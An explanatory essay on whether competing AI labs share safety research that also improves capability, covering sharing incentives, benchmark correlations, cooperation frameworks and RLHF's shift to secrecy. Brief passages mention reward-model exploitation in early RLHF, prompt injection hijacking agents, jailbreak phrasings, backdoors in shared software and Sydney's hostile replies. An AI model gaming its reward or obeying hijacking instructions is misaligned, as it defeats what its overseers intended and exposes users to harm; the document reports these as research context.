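# Do rival AI labs keep sharing safety research once it also improves capabilities?

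## What rival AI labs share, and why they would

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete for customers and researchers, and they also do safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to find and limit the harm they can do. They publish some of this research or share it with one another. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and he cited the airline industry as a precedent (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

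Whether such sharing lasts depends a good deal on what is being shared. Suppose a researcher at one lab finds an odd phrasing that gets past a model's safeguards, and the same phrasing works on every rival's model too. Warning the rivals gives up almost no commercial advantage, since nobody buys a model because its maker knows about a flaw in it. Now suppose a colleague finds a training method that stops the model from inventing facts and makes it follow instructions more closely. The method makes the model both safer and a better product, and a rival who learns it gets both improvements. The lab may therefore be less willing to share the method than the warning.

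The recipe is an alignment method, a way of training a model to do what its developers or users intend. Training on human ratings of a model's answers is the best-known example. The recipe is also capability-relevant, because a rival could use it to build a stronger or more saleable model. A capability gain that safety research causes as a side effect is called a capability externality. People more often worry about the opposite, the alignment tax, which is the capability or money a lab loses by making a model safer. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A method that improves both safety and capability has a negative alignment tax, which benefits the lab that owns it but may make that lab less willing to share it.

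### How findings travel

Open publication reaches every rival at once, along with universities, governments and criminals. Criminals are a concern with the warning about safeguards because it is dual-use research, meaning its results can be used to protect or to harm. A lab can redact a finding, publishing the result without the details needed to repeat it, or embargo it, delaying publication for a fixed period. Releasing code or data reveals more than a paper does. Working code, for example, usually includes the results of months of tuning that a paper can leave out.

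Labs can also cooperate privately. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists possible forms, including reports of incidents and near misses, exchange of alignment methods, and shared computing power for safety work. Labs exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. In other industries, rivals have used an honest broker, a neutral body that holds their confidential data and releases only what they agreed to share. Labs may even do safety research together. Economists call such work pre-competitive when no participant expects to win customers with the result alone. A common test for dangerous behaviour might qualify, but a method for building a better model would not.

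Labs can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot. Each looks for faults the other may have missed, and neither has to explain how it trained its models.

A lab's advances can also reach rivals without any manager's approval. Staff who change employers take what they know with them. Rivals can also try distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, to copy some of a method's effects without learning the method. Both limit how long a secret is worth keeping, though neither is sharing in the ordinary sense.

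### The sharer's sum

A lab gains by sharing a finding with a rival if

d × H + r > c

Here d is how much the finding would reduce the chance of an accident at the rival, and H is the loss that the accident would cause to *the sharer*. A rival's accident could hurt the sharer because frightened customers and legislators are unlikely to distinguish between AI companies, and because the worst accidents would do damage well beyond the rival. The value of what the sharer gets in return is r: the rival's own findings, recruits who want to work where they can publish, and a better reputation. The value of the lead that the sharer gives up is c.

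Suppose, for illustration, that sharing a finding cuts the chance of an accident at the rival by half a percentage point (d), that the accident would cost the sharer $20 billion (H), and that r is $50 million. Then d × H is $100 million, and r + d × H is $150 million. The lab shares the warning about safeguards because c is near zero, but it keeps the training recipe to itself if c is, say, $500 million.

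The lab in this example withholds the recipe even though it takes safety seriously and puts the cost of an accident at a competitor at $20 billion. Safety concerns alone would lead it to share only if H rose to $90 billion or d rose to 2.25 percentage points.

Sharing can be worthwhile for society even when it isn't for the lab. Suppose the accident would cost everyone, including the lab, a total of $200 billion. Sharing the recipe then prevents $1 billion of expected harm, twice what the lab loses by sharing, and its rival gains much of what the lab loses. But the lab decides whether to share, and it counts only its own losses. The same problem weakens its incentive to do the research at all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably undersupplied, because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others.

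Arrangements for sharing work by changing one or more of the terms. The table continues the example, in millions of invented dollars.

| Finding and terms of sharing | d × H | r | c | Net gain to the sharer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about safeguards | 100 | 50 | 0 | +150 |
| Training recipe, published at once | 100 | 50 | 500 | −350 |
| Training recipe, after a three-month embargo | 75 | 50 | 50 | +75 |
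| Training recipe, through an honest broker | 50 | 10 | 20 | +40 |
| Training recipe, under a rule that binds both labs | 100 | 550 | 500 | +150 |

The embargo row is based on two assumptions. The first is that the rival would find the recipe by itself within a year, so a three-month delay loses a quarter of the protection. The second is that most of the lead's value comes from one product launch, which the delay covers. The result depends almost entirely on the second assumption. If the lead instead lost its value steadily over the year, at the same pace as the protection, the lab would withhold the recipe until about six weeks before the rival found it anyway, and publishing that late would add hardly any safety.

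The honest broker in the example tells rivals which failures the recipe removed and how to test for them, but keeps the recipe to itself. Rivals get half the protection, and the lab gets little credit because its name is not on the result. Sharing is still worthwhile because c has fallen almost to zero.

A rule that binds every lab changes r. Each lab gives up a lead worth $500 million but no longer faces a rival's lead worth the same, so the two cancel and the gains in safety and goodwill remain. However, a lab that takes its rival's recipe and hides its own gains $500 million, while one that complies gains $150 million, so the rule needs someone who can tell when a lab is hiding something.

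In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a related choice, how fast each lab pushes its research. In an illustrative scenario, one of three labs slows to the pace that would be best for the three jointly. This reduces catastrophe risk by only 27 percent as much as binding all three labs to that pace would. Gan also considers an ideal form of openness in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and the reason to race disappears. Gan grants that real releases come late and leave things out. They also reach foreign rivals.

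### Rivals who talk anyway

Without the accident term, the inequality becomes r > c. This is close to a rule that Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation, worked out from steel mills in the 1980s. American minimills melted scrap in electric furnaces and competed hard on cost. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988), managers at ten of these firms, the four largest and six picked at random, answered questions about their trade secrets. All ten traded process know-how with other firms, sometimes direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent people to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Von Hippel added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because other managers named it as the exception. Quanex did not trade, and said it had nothing to learn from the minimills.

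In von Hippel's explanation, R is what a firm earns from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and ΔR is the extra it earns while the partner lacks it. When two firms swap pieces of equal value, each loses ΔR on its own piece and gains R on the other's, so each ends with 2R instead of the R + ΔR it would have had without trading. A habit of trading therefore pays if R is larger than ΔR. In any single exchange, though, a firm earns even more, 2R + ΔR, if it takes the other's know-how and shares none of its own. The habit thus survives only among firms that expect to need each other again. A manager at Bayou Steel said that it "must be reciprocal".

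The most suggestive case for AI comes from aerospace. Engineers there told von Hippel and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely, stopped when a competition for an important government contract was near, and resumed once the contract was awarded. Being the only firm to have the know-how was more valuable when a contract was at stake. In effect, the engineers embargoed it until the award, much as an AI lab might hold back research until a product launch.

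These findings may not fully carry over to AI labs. Von Hippel relied on interviews, mostly by telephone, and could not check what firms said about their own trading. The aerospace story is an anecdote. More importantly, most of the know-how was minor, such as a better roller or a flatter furnace roof, and any competent engineer could have worked it out with time and money. A training recipe worth hundreds of millions of dollars is far more valuable. Where know-how was worth a great deal, as in oil and chemicals, experts told von Hippel that firms might license or sell it under formal contracts instead of trading it informally.

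Jeremy Stein's "Conversations among Competitors" (2008) is pure theory, and it asks why a competitor would tell the truth at all. In Stein's model two rivals take turns. Each idea builds on the one before, so a player who keeps an idea back also loses whatever the other would have made of it. Honest talk can continue if

p × β ≥ θ

where p is the chance that the listener comes up with a next idea, β is the fraction of its predecessor's value that each new idea retains, and θ is the share of customers the two firms fight over. With p at 0.5 and β at 0.95, the left side is 0.475. Firms that compete for a tenth of their customers keep talking. Firms that compete for half of them do not. If ideas do not build on each other, honest exchange collapses altogether, because in the model a lie stays hidden until the conversation is over.

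Stein then considers a row of firms and asks whether the second will tell the third what it learned from the first. This is a worse trade than the original conversation, because the second firm gives away every idea accumulated so far in the hope of getting one more. If the firms compete for a tenth of their customers, the second firm shares its ideas only if there are six or fewer. Well-developed ideas therefore stay among a few firms, while rough ones spread much further.

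Frontier labs sell similar products to many of the same customers, so θ is presumably high for them. Stein's account suggests that they would discuss early work in public but keep the finished version private. It also suggests that a lab would talk more readily to a strong rival than to a weak one, because only the strong rival can offer something useful in return.

### Where the sum is too simple

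Even a plain warning can reveal a lab's capabilities to its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure alerted defenders to the need for patches, but it also showed competitors that Anthropic had a model able to find such vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding (2026) builds a formal model around this case in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In it, a lab with evidence of danger weighs the harm that a warning would avert, plus any reward for speaking, against the resources needed to check the evidence and the downside of a rival speeding up in response. This adds a strategic rival to the inequality above.

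Labs that are ahead have the most to lose from pursuit by rivals, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's worked example, which uses numbers chosen for illustration, 18 percent of the advanced labs with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28 percent of the others. Adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the chance that a public warning triggers a rival's pursuit from 61 percent to 8 percent, and raises reporting among the advanced labs to 31 percent. The example shows how much a trusted intermediary might help, even when the finding doesn't include instructions.

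Ding's model also casts doubt on rewarding labs for issuing warnings. When a lab's only return is a lower risk of accident, its willingness to issue a warning despite the drawbacks is good evidence that the warning makes things safer. With enough publicity or subsidy, the lab will also issue warnings that do more harm by provoking racing than they prevent.

The fall in risk, d, can also shrink, because a rival that receives a safety method may use part of the improvement to go faster. In Gan's model, when safety research becomes more productive for all labs, they race faster, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

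When a lab has several rivals, a leak to one of them can also lead it to publish research it would otherwise never have published. Once the first rival has the recipe, most of the lab's lead is gone. In the invented example, telling a second rival might then cost the lab only $60 million, while the safety benefit would still be worth $100 million.

Nobody knows c in advance. A finding that is probably worthless to competitors but has a one in ten chance of being worth $5 billion has the same expected cost as the $500 million recipe. Because the lab can publish later if the finding turns out to be harmless, but can't undo publication, it has a reason to wait, even with a lot of safety research that would have been safe to share.

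Finally, individual employees do the sharing, not firms. Von Hippel suggests that an engineer may help colleagues at rival firms partly to improve the chance of a job there, and top management in some industries did not seem to know how much their employees shared. One steel minimill could roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and it earned an extra $140 a ton for several years. Then its production people told a competitor how to make it at a trade association meeting, which made the sales department furious.

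## Which safety research also improves capability

The most direct way to tell whether a training method affects capabilities is to train two copies of the same model, one with the method and one without, and compare them on maths, reading and general knowledge. Each method needs its own experiment, and before publication only the lab that owns the method can run it.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used an easier method. They looked at benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress, and asked which safety benchmarks a company could improve on simply by building a stronger model. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting that kind of improvement as progress on safety. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

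### From many test scores to one

They began with 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have been further trained to hold conversations. They collected each model's scores on twelve tests of general ability, including school maths, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more widely spread scores would not count for more.

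Next they boiled the twelve scores down to one number per model:

capability score of model i = w₁ × Bᵢ₁ + w₂ × Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂ × Bᵢ₁₂

Here Bᵢ₁ is the model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The weights, which statisticians call the first principal component, make the models' combined scores differ as much as possible. The combined score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variance in the chat models' scores and 78.3 percent in the base models'. It accounts for so much because a model that is good at medical questions is usually good at maths too. Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, a large model, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.

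Finally, Ren and colleagues adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a safety benchmark at that level is no more distinct from capability than another capability test would be. They treated anything below 0.40 as low.

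| Pattern | What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena) | 0.79, 0.62 |
| Rises | Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Rises | Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Rises | Hard questions used in research on supervising AI (GPQA, QuALITY) | 0.78, 0.89 |
| Rises | Coping with misleading or altered text (three older tests) | 0.46 to 0.82 |
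| Little link | Social bias (three tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Little link | Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that get past safeguards (three tests) | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Falls | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Falls | Not just repeating the user's opinion (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Falls | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks (WMDP) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

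Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. Human preference scores rose because people like clever assistants and vote for them. Safety scores on WMDP, a test of weapons-related knowledge, tend to fall as models get stronger, because a model earns a high safety score by answering the questions wrongly, and stronger models know more biology, including the dangerous parts.

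A safety benchmark's name is a poor guide to whether its scores track capability. A well-calibrated model, for instance, is right about 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so a stronger model gets a better Brier score even if its calibration hasn't improved. In the bias test BBQ, the ambiguous questions, which have no clear answer, showed little link to capability. The unambiguous questions, which BBQ includes only as a comparison, had a correlation of 0.77, but Google DeepMind still reported results on them as a safety measure.

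### What has changed since 2024

Current models are far stronger than the ones in that study, so its correlations are best read as describing earlier models. The idea of a single capability score has held up, though. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that one factor explains 79.4 percent of the variance in the scores of a recent set of frontier models.

The link between capability and safety looks weaker on newer tests, which often measure models' behavior as agents. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena rating, which Ren and colleagues had listed as an alignment benchmark a year earlier. The use of the same leaderboard for both suggests that capability and alignment are closely related when "alignment" means pleasing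 users.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how much the measured correlation between capability and misalignment depends on the choice of models. Its size was 0.45 among the first 21 models and fell to 0.16 when 19 newer models were added, although the second estimate is uncertain enough that 0.45 could still be right. Within single companies, the correlation was positive for some and negative for others. Models of similar ability from different companies also differed in safety. If capability doesn't determine how safe a model is, some labs probably have safety knowledge that others lack and that they could exchange.

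Rival labs may have different safety research to exchange. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the 2024 code and data to compare nine benchmarks whose scores capability does not drive. The three jailbreak tests ranked models in much the same order, but the rankings on many of the other benchmarks had little correlation with one another. Unlike capability, safety is not close to being a single quantity, so a lab can be ahead on one part of it and behind on another.

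The tests are also changing. On one older jailbreak test, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so it can't be used to compare those 11. Researchers have mostly counted a refusal as the safe response to a harmful question. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), they increasingly want safe answers to be helpful too, for example by explaining why the model can't comply. That is a better definition of a good answer, but it will probably tie safety scores more closely to capability again.

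### What the correlations leave out

A lab can't tell from these correlations whether to share a method, because they compare models that differ in size, data and much else. They don't show what happens when someone adds one technique to one model. Training a model to repeat fewer misconceptions doesn't necessarily make it stronger, even though stronger models repeat fewer of them. If a lab trained a model to stop repeating fifty popular myths, for example, its TruthfulQA score would go up but its maths would stay the same, so a rival would gain very little from the method.

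Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers hold the model constant. But they object that people tend to stop holding it constant once a benchmark becomes popular, because building a stronger model is an easier way to raise the score. That is a good reason to distrust a company's press release, but it matters much less when a lab decides privately whether to share its research, because the lab has nothing to gain by fooling itself.

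The correlations can also make a commercially valuable method look harmless to share, because no capability benchmark measures how saleable a model is. Customers hesitate to let AI agents into their email and files, partly because an outsider can hijack an agent with instructions hidden in a web page. A reliable defence might not raise a model's score on any of the twelve capability tests, but it could let a lab sell agents to banks.

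The 2024 study has no score for interpretability, research into how models work inside, because the field had no well-established benchmarks.

### What cooperation would give away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what rival states would have to show each other to work together, with the United States and China as the main example. It considers four risks. Joint research could advance the world's most capable models, including their dangerous abilities, or help a rival catch up. It could also expose secrets outside AI, such as how a country protects its digital infrastructure, or give a partner an opening to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

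The safest area in their ratings is protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. These carry minimal risk on all four counts because they record what rivals already know. Verification is nearly as safe. It means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. The two sides can agree beforehand on what inspectors will see, as countries did under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over one another's territory but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Some risk remains, because inspectors in a data centre may see more than was agreed, and a partner who helps design the checks could build in a way to cheat.

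Sharing evaluation methods is riskier. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers have to get its best possible performance, and the techniques for doing so also work on ordinary tasks. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and the system prompts of some reasoning models now include that instruction. Bucknall and colleagues rate the risk of helping a rival this way as minimal to moderate, and the risk of exposing sensitive knowledge as moderate. They give shared infrastructure similar ratings, plus a moderate one for misuse, because computers bought for safety research can train any model. But partners who share a machine can more easily see how the others use it.

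None of the four areas gets a rating above moderate, in large part because Bucknall and colleagues chose areas where cooperation was already emerging or had prominent supporters. They name training on human feedback as safety work that also improves performance, but do not rate it. The ratings are expert judgements, supported by reasons but not by measurements.

Much of the reasoning about states also applies to companies. The risk of helping a rival catch up is the term c in the sharer's sum, and the secrets at risk are trade secrets rather than national ones. Sabotage seems less likely between two companies subject to the same courts, although a joint test may still give a competitor access to an unreleased model. A company would probably also worry less than a state about advancing the whole frontier, as long as it reaches the new frontier too. Companies also have their own reasons to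 cooperate, such as making their products work together.

Even bitter rivals have shared safety technology when it was useless for anything else. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. In the sharer's sum, H was enormous and c was close to zero.

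### Areas of mutual interest

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) applies this thinking to both companies and states. It came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who took part as individuals. It uses the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". Its examples are the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable, records of serious incidents, lessons about which risk-management frameworks work, and warnings that a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world. But it notes that methods for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

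The conference met again in May 2026, with 13 countries, and its list grew to include filters that keep child abuse material and bioweapon protocols out of training data, ways to manage models that anyone can download, hardware that can prove what a computer is running without revealing trade secrets, and common standards for AI agents. The filters are perhaps the best example, because no developer wants that material in its data.

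The definition of mutual interest also changed. The 2025 wording covers any finding whose benefits to the sharer exceed c, even if c is large. The 2026 wording covers research on which developers can work together with minimal downside, so c must be small, and the participants also made an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Whether or not they meant to narrow the definition, a training recipe worth $500 million could have qualified under the 2025 wording but can't under the 2026 wording. The participants also used the term "safetywashing" in a warning about scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They pointed out that such methods could also help companies build models that people can't monitor.

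Both meetings compared AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every order but still work together on safety information and standards. The comparison suits incident reports, because knowing why a competitor's plane crashed helps an engineer avoid the same crash but does little to help anyone build a cheaper plane. It doesn't suit alignment methods that also improve the product, which are more like wing designs, and Boeing doesn't share those with Airbus. The agreement between the Singapore lists and the ratings for states is not independent confirmation, because *The Singapore Consensus* cites those ratings and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann worked on both.

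The table below ranks research areas by how much a rival would probably gain from them. The ranking is a judgement based on the correlations, the ratings and commercial common sense, and a particular method may be worth far more or less than its area's rank suggests.

| Research area | Likely value to a rival | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, risk thresholds, protocols | Very low | They help nobody build a better model |
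| Filters for harmful data, removal of weapons knowledge | Low | Hardly any legitimate customer misses what they remove |
| Verification of claims about AI systems | Low | It confirms known claims, though inspections may expose hardware |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Moderate | Tricks for drawing out abilities also work on ordinary tasks |
| Defences against jailbreaks and hijacking | Moderate | Little link to capability, but they make agents easier to sell |
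| Interpretability | Uncertain | No established benchmark in 2024, and uses are hard to foresee |
| Scalable oversight, including rewards for correct reasoning steps | High | The usual benchmarks mostly reward better answers to hard questions |
| Training on human preferences | High | People prefer more capable assistants |

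## How training from human feedback went from open method to private recipe

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, began as safety research. Researchers at two competing labs published it together in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. By March 2023, OpenAI would say that it used RLHF but would not explain how it did so.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something, receives a score, and adjusts so as to score higher next time. A video game supplies the score ready-made. But nobody knows how to write a score for cleaning a table or answering a question helpfully, and a rough substitute tends to produce a system that scores well without doing what anyone wanted. People can usually tell which of two attempts is better, though, and RLHF turns those judgements into a score:

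1. People look at pairs of the system's attempts and pick the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each attempt a score that predicts what people would pick.
3. The system trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model supplying the score.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked choices to scores with a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If the reward model gives two attempts the scores A and B, then

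chance that a person prefers the first = e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Two attempts with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, while a lead of one point raises the chance to 73 percent and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score any number of attempts that no person has seen, so training needs relatively few human judgments.

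### A backflip in under an hour

Christiano worked at OpenAI and Jan Leike at Google's DeepMind. They and their colleagues presented the method as a step towards dealing with AI systems whose objectives don't match human values.

In their main experiment, simulated robots learned eight tasks without seeing the real score. For most tasks, contractors watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two and chose between them, taking three to five seconds each time. After 700 choices, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human choices, the method matched or beat ordinary training on some, but it never got past the first level of Q*bert.

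The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no ready-made score. The training took 900 human choices and less than an hour of human time. For a typical Atari run, they estimated the cost at about $25 of computing and $36 of labour at the US minimum wage.

When the researchers collected all the human choices at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and the system exploited the gaps. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies. People therefore have to keep judging as the system changes, so a copy of last year's judgements is much less useful to a rival than a team that can produce new ones.

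None of this was worth much to a competitor in 2017, so c, the cost of sharing in the sharer's sum, was about zero.

### When it became worth money

OpenAI's researchers then turned to language models. Christiano recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that a first project finished in 2019 and a follow-up refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some of the team then began building it into products.

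The products needed training from human feedback because a model like GPT-3 has learned only to continue text, and on the web a request is not always followed by an answer. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried to fix this. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons for training the reward model.

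The reinforcement learning came last, with two safeguards. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model discouraged answers that the reward model scored highly but a person would not have liked. Mixing in some ordinary text prediction reduced, but did not eliminate, the alignment tax, which in this case meant worse scores on reading comprehension and translation.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. When answers were supposed to come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The final training run for the largest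 version used 1.6 percent as much computing power as training GPT-3.

People preferred the small InstructGPT model's answers to the larger GPT-3's on the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers sent, though the small model did not know more. For a company with customers, that is close to the definition of a better product, and Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that for those customers alignment was a better investment than larger models. But InstructGPT was not obviously safer in every respect. The researchers had trained it to put helpfulness first, so it usually obeyed harmful requests, and when told to be toxic it was more toxic than GPT-3.

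A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that the alignment tax depended on model size. Small models got worse at a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt had no worked examples, and as well as before when it did. RLHF also improved the programming ability of models already trained on computer code. For the large models, which were the ones companies would want to sell, the tax was therefore negative.

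Anthropic collected separate judgements on which answer was more helpful and which was more harmful. When people judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained for helpfulness alone to models trained for both. Training a model to refuse harmful requests, such as help planning a bank robbery, still made it seem less helpful, and the commercial value of RLHF lay mainly in the helpfulness training.

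Anthropic released its helpfulness comparisons with the paper and promised to release the harmlessness ones later. Bai and colleagues argued that labs should keep alignment data separate from commercial data and share the alignment data openly. They suggested that an independent organisation might one day produce a high-quality shared set. They noted that some labs might cite users' privacy as a reason for secrecy, and warned that if alignment became a protected commercial advantage, AI as a whole could become less safe.

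They saw no way that alignment data could do harm, which seems too strong. In the same paper they observed that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can train a harmful one by reversing the sign of the reward. OpenAI had already done this by accident, through a bug in an early experiment with GPT-2. There is therefore a safety case for withholding some of the data, but it is hard to see how it would apply to judgements about which answer gives clearer cooking advice.

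Labs were still publishing their methods at the end of 2022. *Constitutional AI*, published by Anthropic that December, explained how to replace human judgements of harmfulness with an AI model's, while people still judged helpfulness.

### Should anyone have done it?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Two months later, Christiano, who had left OpenAI at the start of 2021, published a defence of the earlier work, answering people in AI safety who thought it had mostly sped up a dangerous technology.

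The defence is that RLHF was a necessary first step and did little harm. Before 2017, most researchers Christiano talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong with it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, needed the same methods. As for the harm, Christiano argued that imitating good examples works nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. His "wild" guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

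Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. Habryka thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion of investment in AI. The figure began as a best guess, and Habryka supported it with a rough calculation after Christiano challenged it. If the world invested $200 billion to $500 billion a year, and the success or failure of products could move that total by $50 billion to $125 billion, ChatGPT needed to account for only 8 to 20 percent of the movement to add $10 billion. When Reuters reported an estimate of 100 million monthly users after two months, a reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

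Christiano was willing to accept the $10 billion once it was clear that it meant 2 to 5 percent of all investment. He and Habryka also ended up closer on timing than their tone suggested. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought forward AI with human-level generality by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks.

They never settled how much of the effect was due to RLHF. Christiano credited the free, easy chat window and the public not having noticed how good the models already were. He also pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, and judged the difference between them to be modest. But as another commenter explained, the model without RLHF had learned to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest. Both models depended on human feedback, so the comparison tests only the last step, the reinforcement learning.

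Habryka's side had its own natural experiment in Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in February 2023 that became notorious for its hostile replies. The writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF made the difference between a product and an embarrassment. But Microsoft may simply have done a poor job, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not.

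Another comment in the thread suggested that RLHF adds only a little to a model's good answers but does much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide whether to launch largely by how well they can prevent bad ones. If that is right, preventing bad answers was what made RLHF commercially valuable, so labs could not publish a safety part and keep a separate commercial part private.

Another critic argued that if companies would have invented RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing by doing it first, and if not, they did harm. Christiano replied that the main effect of any scientific work is to make things happen sooner, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but the harm also came sooner, and Christiano conceded that the benefits had arrived late. He had expected the follow-up work on debate to get going with fairly small models, but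 underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. The safety researchers could have waited, and in the meantime worked on something that small models could do.

Nearly all of this concerns whether to do the research, not whether to publish it. The record gives less reason to fault the decision to publish in 2017. The method was public for five years before ChatGPT, yet by Habryka's account, the only capabilities-focused labs that built their own RLHF operations in that time were OpenAI and Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. If that is roughly correct, rivals gained little from reading about the method. They learned how valuable it was when ChatGPT reached 100 million users.

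### What OpenAI stopped publishing

Four months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which confirmed in one sentence that the company had used RLHF on the new model. In the next sentence, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for not giving further details.

| Detail | InstructGPT, March 2022 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
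|---|---|---|
| Use of RLHF | Full description | Confirmed in one sentence |
| Size of the main model | 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters | Withheld |
| Human data for training | Number of prompts at each stage, and how contractors labelled them | Withheld |
| Computing power for training | 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model's final run | Withheld |
| How often people preferred it | 85 percent of the time over GPT-3 | 70 percent of the time over GPT-3.5 |

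OpenAI withheld everything from hardware to training method at once, so the report doesn't show that it considered RLHF specifically a secret. Outsiders also can't tell how much each of the two reasons, competition and safety, mattered. For RLHF, though, competition is the more convincing reason, because a rival that learns to make its model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests poses little danger to the public.

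The recipe would have helped a rival make a model that people want to use, rather than one that scores higher on exams. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams with and without RLHF, and concluded that its exam ability came mainly from the earlier training on text. A lab that looked only at exam scores would have put c near zero and published the recipe.

OpenAI still described the risks it foresaw from GPT-4 and some of its countermeasures, including having outside experts attack the model. It also planned to share more technical details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. But it no longer published enough for a competitor to repeat the training.

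### What labs disclose now

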